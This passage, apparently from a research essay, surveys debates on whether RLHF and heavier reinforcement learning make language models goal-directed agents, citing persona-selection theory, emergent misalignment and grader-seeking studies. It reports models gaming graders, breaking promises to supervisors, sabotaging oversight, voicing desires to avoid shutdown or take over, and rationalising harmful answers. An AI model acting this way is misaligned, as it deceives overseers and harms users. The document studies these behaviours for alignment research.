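A commenter replied that the nearest existing example was text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on highly rated samples and which had still collapsed. The commenter also objected that a model after RLHF still outputs a probability distribution, and that pretraining could equally be described as building an agent by copying an expert, with the internet as the expert. Steiner suggested that fine-tuning a model on its own best outputs might amount to a step of reinforcement learning. He conceded that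 he had been sloppy to say that RLHF maximizes the score, since the penalty prevents that. But he still described the model as a kind of agent, one that makes whichever changes to the base model's probabilities gain the most reward within the limit set by the penalty.

The collapse of text-davinci-002 is better evidence against filtered imitation in practice than against conditioning. Conditioning on an event with probability p can multiply the probability of any response by at most 1/p. If one response in ten earns a top rating, conditioning on that rating can raise a one-in-a-thousand response to at most one in a hundred. Conditioning on a fairly common rating therefore could not have made davinci's varied answers about bugs nearly identical. The extra narrowing must have come from fine-tuning, perhaps through overfitting, or from the models that supplied the samples. Steiner's own proposal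 remained untested on this point. He knew of nobody who had checked decision transformers for mode collapse, and thought someone should.

### What difference a model without goals would make

In January 2023 Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. One criticism he considered was that RLHF is less safe than imitation or conditioning. He thought this was probably false for equally useful models, though he was uncertain. He suspected that the differences were small and that only experiments could settle the question.

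Jozdien, a pseudonymous commenter, defended the criticism. A pretrained model's outputs reflect what is likely in our world, and Jozdien thought this made them relatively safe to use. Jozdien argued that training a model to be polite makes its outputs reflect a world that differs from ours in more than politeness, and in ways that are hard to foresee, because politeness is connected to many other things the model represents. Christiano answered that nearly all the effects under discussion came from supervised fine-tuning. He could not see what safety property a model loses when it predicts human demonstrators instead of internet text, and said the idea felt like magical thinking. Asking a base model which action leads to a certain consequence seemed to him far less safe than having a model predict demonstrations made in a laboratory. Jozdien agreed that the concern applied to fine-tuning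 as well, but expected developers to scale RLHF up much further.

Another commenter tried to state the missing property, arguing that a model that predicts accurately may portray an agent that works against its users, but has no stake in the outcome itself. If fine-tuning biases the model's predictions, and the bias amounts to a goal, then the model itself is "fighting you". Christiano asked what people could do in practice about the accurate predictor that they couldn't do about the model with a goal, since both produce actions that are expected to have certain effects.

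The commenter answered with a thought experiment. Developers use reinforcement learning to train one model to score well on a truth probe, which estimates from a network's internal activity whether it is being honest. They then train a second model to copy the first one's outputs. Both models give the same answers, but the first should score higher on the probe because training shaped its internal activity to satisfy the probe. The second model's internal activity would not be distorted in this way. More generally, the commenter argued, a goal that changed a predictor's outputs would make its predictions worse, and training would correct it. A predictor would therefore have no incentive to disguise its workings, and people could study and correct it more easily.

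This answers Christiano's question by identifying something people could do with one model but not the other, even when their outputs match. But it does not show that RLHF creates the problem. The first model becomes misleading because its reward depends on the probe, whereas ordinary RLHF scores only the text. Bad predictions are also corrected only during training, and only where a goal changes the output, so a disposition that never affects the training text would survive. The commenter objected mainly to fine-tuning that departs from accurately predicting human demonstrators, and did not think RLHF was inherently broken.

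Later posts developed the idea under the name of goal agnosticism. The *FAQ* on the subject defines a goal-agnostic system as one with no goal of its own about the outside world, and so no reason of its own to seek power or resources there. *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow* explains why pretraining might produce such a system. Pretraining compares the model's prediction for every token with a known answer, and fewer unwanted goals can satisfy such a huge number of constraints. RLHF typically gives one score to a whole response, which leaves much more room for unwanted goals.

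On this account, the size of the KL penalty should matter a great deal. The penalty adds up a term for each token in a response, so a large coefficient β restores some of the dense constraint that the reward lacks. This gives light RLHF a plausible advantage over strong RL, although the per-token terms keep the model close to its starting point and do not compare it with real text.

Other commenters doubted that conditioning would avoid agents. Sam Marks imagined marking a model's best outputs with the word "GOOD" and then asking for more outputs with that mark. The best outputs would tend to come when the model was imitating someone useful, and useful characters tend to be capable agents, so conditioning would select an agentic character about as strongly as RLHF would. Some participants had cited an Anthropic study as evidence that RLHF makes models agentic, because an RLHF model in the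 study gave answers expressing a desire not to be shut down. One reader pointed out that the study had found much the same behaviour in sufficiently large models without RLHF. Christiano did not think such answers were good evidence that a model was deceiving its trainers.

### Comparing the methods at equal capability

Christiano's condition of equal usefulness matters because a lightly trained model may seem safer if it also does less. In the example with three responses, any policy with an average reward of 1.94 must give C a probability of at least 94%, whether it was produced by filtering, RLHF or imitation. Any difference in safety must therefore come from elsewhere, such as the model's internal workings or its behaviour on prompts outside the training set.

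But real prompts have many high-scoring responses, and the methods may favor different ones. By the KL result, π* is the closest to π₀ of all policies with the same average reward, because a closer one would have scored higher on the objective. The penalty's advantage is that π* earns its reward mostly with responses the starting model was already fairly likely to give, whereas unpenalized training doesn't favor those over strange ones. Christiano saw a similar advantage in imitation. A model that copies a demonstrator will not deliberately do what the demonstrator would not, whereas a model trained with RLHF may find creative and harmful ways to get reward. He worried mainly about systems that might disempower people to get a high score.

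The advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. Imitation cannot make a model much more capable than its demonstrators, and conditioning on results the demonstrators rarely achieve relies on the unusual cases that worried Hubinger and colleagues. A light update is enough only when the starting model already gives good responses fairly often.

Researchers disagreed about how much usefulness developers would lose by avoiding RLHF in 2023. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had much the same impact if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues. Habryka thought RLHF was much better at stopping a chatbot from saying things its developer would regret. He cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which had become notorious for hostile replies and which an outside observer guessed had not been through RLHF. Others blamed poor training data, noting that Sydney repeated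 itself more than other models trained without RLHF. The argument about Sydney rested on a guess about how Microsoft had trained it, so it could not show how much usefulness developers would lose.

Most of this debate assumed that RLHF would remain a fairly small adjustment. In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued that RLHF was barely reinforcement learning at all. A system learning Go is trained on the actual objective, winning, whereas he called RLHF's reward model only "a vibe check", a statistical guess at what raters will like. He argued that developers could not run RLHF for long before the language model learned to exploit errors in that guess. Karpathy thought that nobody had yet convincingly shown full reinforcement learning on a language model at scale in an open domain, because it is hard to objectively score something like a summary of an article. His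 account supported the view that RLHF, as practiced in 2024, made only light changes to a model. Large-scale reinforcement learning has since become standard on tasks where a program can check the answer, and such training can run for much longer before the score stops being a useful measure.

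## Evidence from models trained with much more reinforcement learning (2025 and 2026)

Developers greatly increased the amount of training after pretraining during 2025. In February 2026, the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah gave the simulator view its current form in *The Persona Selection Model*. They hold that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of these, the Assistant, whose traits mostly determine how a chatbot behaves. The theory also predicts that rewarding a response in training will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it, in all contexts.

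This leaves open whether anything besides the Assistant has goals, and Marks and colleagues describe a range of answers. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant but has no goals of its own, just as the laws of physics have none in janus's analogy. At the other end, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off to pursue its own goals.

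A third view, between these two, is that a simple mechanism, the router, chooses which character to run. If developers train a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to portray a liar. Or it could learn to portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Bob honestly doesn't know, so the system would deceive its users without any character lying. Giving the Assistant good intentions is enough if the operating-system view is right, but it might not be on the other two views.

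### Emergent misalignment and the toxic persona

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world in reply to unrelated questions. The persona selection model predicts this effect, called emergent misalignment. Someone who slips flaws into another person's code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on such answers makes a malicious Assistant more likely. Marks and colleagues explain in the same way why a model trained to use archaic names for birds also began to give the number of US states as 38, as it was in the 1880s.

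In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the mechanism. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, in this case 2.1 million. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad answers, then added each one to the activity of the original GPT-4o. The feature with the strongest effect, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original model answer like a comic villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehavior.

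Wang and colleagues also produced the effect without giving the model examples to imitate. They trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. The model became broadly misaligned, and a "bad boy" persona sometimes appeared in its written reasoning. The reward was only a number, which seems too little information to teach a whole character, so the training probably strengthened one that the model could already portray.

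The training could instead have created a goal of harming people, which would explain the malicious answers but not their style. A model trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank, and several of the strongest features concerned sarcasm. A competent agent with that goal would have reason to be subtler. The misalignment was also easy to remove, since fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code reduced it to 0.1% of answers. However, a villainous character also has goals, and a model that portrays one competently could be dangerous.

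Later work traced such characters to the training text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models and linked them to web documents about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature could cause as many as 62% of answers to be misaligned. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that when a model is trained on stories in which two characters behave in opposite ways, its Assistant behaves like the character who is more similar to an AI assistant.

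### Cheating with and without permission

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a related effect in the kind of reinforcement learning that produces commercial models, rather than in artificial training sets like insecure code and bad car advice. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more misaligned in other situations. When the researchers changed the training prompts to say that cheating was acceptable, the misalignment spread less, even though training still rewarded the cheating.

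Marks and colleagues compare this method, called inoculation prompting, to a school play. A child who is praised for playing a bully learns to act, while praise for real bullying would teach the child to be a bully. Similarly, cheating is no longer evidence of a bad character when the prompt permits it.

An explanation based on reward also fits. If developers forbid cheating but the grader rewards it, training teaches the model to prioritize satisfying the grader over following the developers' instructions. Permitting cheating removes this conflict, which is roughly how Højmark and colleagues explain the benefit of inoculation. The explanation accounts less well for malicious behavior that no grader would reward.

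Models that learn to cheat do not always become broadly misaligned. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but it still scored zero on their main test of misalignment. The toxic persona feature nevertheless became more active. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also warns that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment until a particular context triggers it, so a clean test result can be misleading.

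### The coin-flip test

Marks and colleagues also examined what Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicts when the Assistant is not speaking. They gave it a message in which a user offers two tasks and flips a coin to choose between them. Heads means calculating the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The message stops just before the result. Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants with different tasks and coin assignments, it favored the side that led to its preferred task, while its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

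A pure predictor should treat the coin as fair. Post-training adjusts only the Assistant's replies, so it does not directly train the model on how users' messages continue. Yet the model favors a word that leads to a task the Assistant prefers, which resembles the steering that consequence-blindness is supposed to rule out.

But this does not require an agent behind the Assistant. The Assistant's preferences may have spread to the other characters the model portrays, or the model may have learned to expect events to go as the Assistant would like, and neither explanation involves a plan. Post-trained models also mostly behave like base models outside a conversation. Claude Opus 4.6, prompted without chat formatting to write a poem about cats, treated the request as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file.

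In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) repeated the test on 13 pairs of open-weight models, varying the order of the tasks and which side of the coin each was assigned to, to cancel any general tendency to answer "heads". The base models stayed close to 50%, while the chat version of Qwen 2.5 14B gave the harmless side about 83%. This bias generally grew with model size.

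Intermediate versions of the Olmo models show when the bias appears. In a 32-billion-parameter chat model, it was absent after supervised fine-tuning and rose sharply when the developers trained the model on preferences between chat answers, the stage closest to RLHF. Later reinforcement learning on checkable answers left the bias unchanged in one test format and increased it in another. A related reasoning model went through the same stages, but its preference data compared the quality of reasoning, and it never developed the bias. The content of the preferences seems to have mattered more than the use of reinforcement learning.

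The bias also changed with the Assistant's character. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on reckless advice about extreme sports shifted the coin flip towards the harmful task, even though the training adjusted only the Assistant's replies. Nguyen thinks the results fit two explanations: the Assistant's traits have spread beyond its replies, or the predictor has acquired preferences of its own. Training several models to have distinct characters and checking whether each model's bias matches its character could help tell these explanations apart.

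### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Marks and colleagues expect personas to explain more of a model's behavior if post-training mostly draws out abilities that the base model already has. Some experiments support that view of post-training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identifies 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each, much as Chaudhry's base model caught up on counting problems. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that a base model can do nearly as well as the version trained with reinforcement learning if researchers choose only the first two tokens of its answer.

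Other results suggest that training can add new abilities. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to learn the skill from scratch, but also one in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes. The study of the 29 problems concludes that longer reinforcement learning can bring modest but real gains in reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a suitable sequence of problems can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

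The distinction is partly a matter of degree, because a base model gives every possible text some probability. If a task takes 200 correct decisions in a row and the base model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will finish the task less than once in a billion attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the figure for each decision to 99.9%, the model will succeed about 82% of the time. Training has then made the task practically achievable by making the model more reliable at decisions it could already get right. Results from 64 attempts at school problems are therefore weak evidence about long tasks.

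A new ability also would not show that the model had a new goal. Reinforcement learning could make the Assistant far better at mathematics without changing its character, or it could produce a new goal that the model pursues using only abilities it already had.

### Whether the Assistant survives heavier training

Marks and colleagues wrote that their model of AI assistants had not seemed to become less useful during 2025, though they had not measured this. They expect training to reuse personas because the network already has them, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes. But reinforcement learning can also produce an agent with no persona, as it did with programs that learned Go from scratch. Marks and colleagues therefore find it plausible that much more reinforcement learning will make their model substantially less useful.

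Daniel Kokotajlo, a coauthor of the forecast *AI 2027*, replied with its account of how this might happen. In that account, developers first train a model to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and training on long tasks then distorts that identity. The model's concept of honesty shifts so that convenient falsehoods no longer count as lies. Habits such as acquiring resources and flattering people begin as ways to achieve other goals and gradually become goals themselves. Kokotajlo agreed with a summary of his view in which something descended from the Assistant remains but increasingly resembles no persona in the pretraining data. He did not expect a separate agent to form behind the Assistant.

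*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona selection model for present systems but argues that it will fail for superintelligence. Pretraining text contains no examples of a superintelligent AI, so the network would have to extrapolate from characters it knows. People who became much more intelligent might revise their values by reflecting on them. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming is a different process, and the essay argues that there is no reason to expect it to lead to the same values. One commenter replied that a model would not suddenly start predicting a new character when it became superintelligent, so traits that training had reinforced all along should mostly persist. Another suggested using personas only to produce trustworthy AI safety researchers of about human ability, which would avoid the extrapolation.

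Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris had offered a more general way to forecast motives in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025). They treat training as selection among patterns of computation, which gain influence when the behavior they cause earns reward. On this account, three kinds of motive do especially well:

- A reward-seeker pursues the reward itself. Mallen and Shlegeris group it with systems that pursue something closely tied to being selected.
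- A schemer wants something else, and behaves well in training to gain influence later.
- A patchwork of narrower motives can also earn full reward if together they cover every training situation.

The motives that developers intend do worse when the grader makes mistakes, because a model with those motives passes up the reward for cheating.

In this account, an AI's motives depend both on selection and on which motives were more likely from the start. Mallen and Shlegeris think current models stay fairly close to their pretrained behavior partly because they never try many of the cheats that training would reward. They expect imitation to matter less as reinforcement learning increases. This matches the KL result, in which the base model has less influence as the penalty weakens. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the account omits how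 an AI's own reflection might change its motives.

### Reward-seeking and split personas

Højmark and colleagues ran tests on o3 in July 2026 that bear on this forecast, covering honesty as well as coding style. In the honesty tests, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping its word and completing the task. As in the coding tests, the researchers had used invented documents to teach one copy of the model that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy the reverse. At a late stage of reinforcement learning, the first copy broke its promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. At an early stage, the figures were 40% and 24%. Over the training run, the model's honesty came to depend more on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty.

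Training that rewarded cheating had a similar effect. It increased the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The o3 evidence comes from a single run without safety training, so it does not show how the released model behaves. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, which reports that unspoken reasoning about graders increased over training. Steering the model away from its internal representation of the grader lowered its reward.

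A model with several personas might behave this way, though a single, consistently helpful Assistant would not. *RL creates split personas* argues that heavy reinforcement learning teaches a model to adopt whichever persona earns reward in a given context. If cheating earns reward only in complex programming tasks, other training undoes the general lesson that cheating is fine, but the model still learns that it is fine in those tasks. This account is close to both the router and the patchwork of motives.

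The post applies the idea to an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a software package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. If training sometimes rewards such attacks and never penalizes them, reinforcement learning will favor the belief that they take place in a simulation, because that belief makes them seem acceptable.

The post contains no new experiments, and it concedes that split personas do not really explain why models mention graders more as training continues. A commenter added that, according to its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic had trained Claude Opus 4.8 on a broad range of real cheats and found that the model became very reward-seeking without emergent misalignment. This counts against the idea that learning to cheat always produces a villainous persona. The commenter was also unsure what the persona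 selection model would have predicted in advance about models trying to please graders. That is a serious weakness, because a theory does not explain much if its proponents can add a new persona after each surprising result.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, studied what happens when reward conflicts with a trained character. They taught gpt-oss-20b a set of rules that included avoiding harm, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The character training slowed the shift toward harmful answers but did not prevent it. By the end, the model reasoned before nearly all of its harmful answers that its rules did not apply, for instance because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The original gpt-oss-20b, trained with the same reward, reasoned this way before only about a third of its harmful answers. The trained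 character therefore still influenced the model's reasoning. This resembles the distorted concepts in Kokotajlo's scenario more than an alien agent that had only been pretending to have that character.

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a character. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues) describes how OpenAI researchers rewarded models for beneficial behavior in realistic situations. According to a summary by Khursheed and colleagues, these models resisted later harmful fine-tuning better than a baseline trained with the same amount of computation. The AI company Reflection applies the persona view in its training. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to reward the model for keeping its identity as a helpful assistant when users try to change it.
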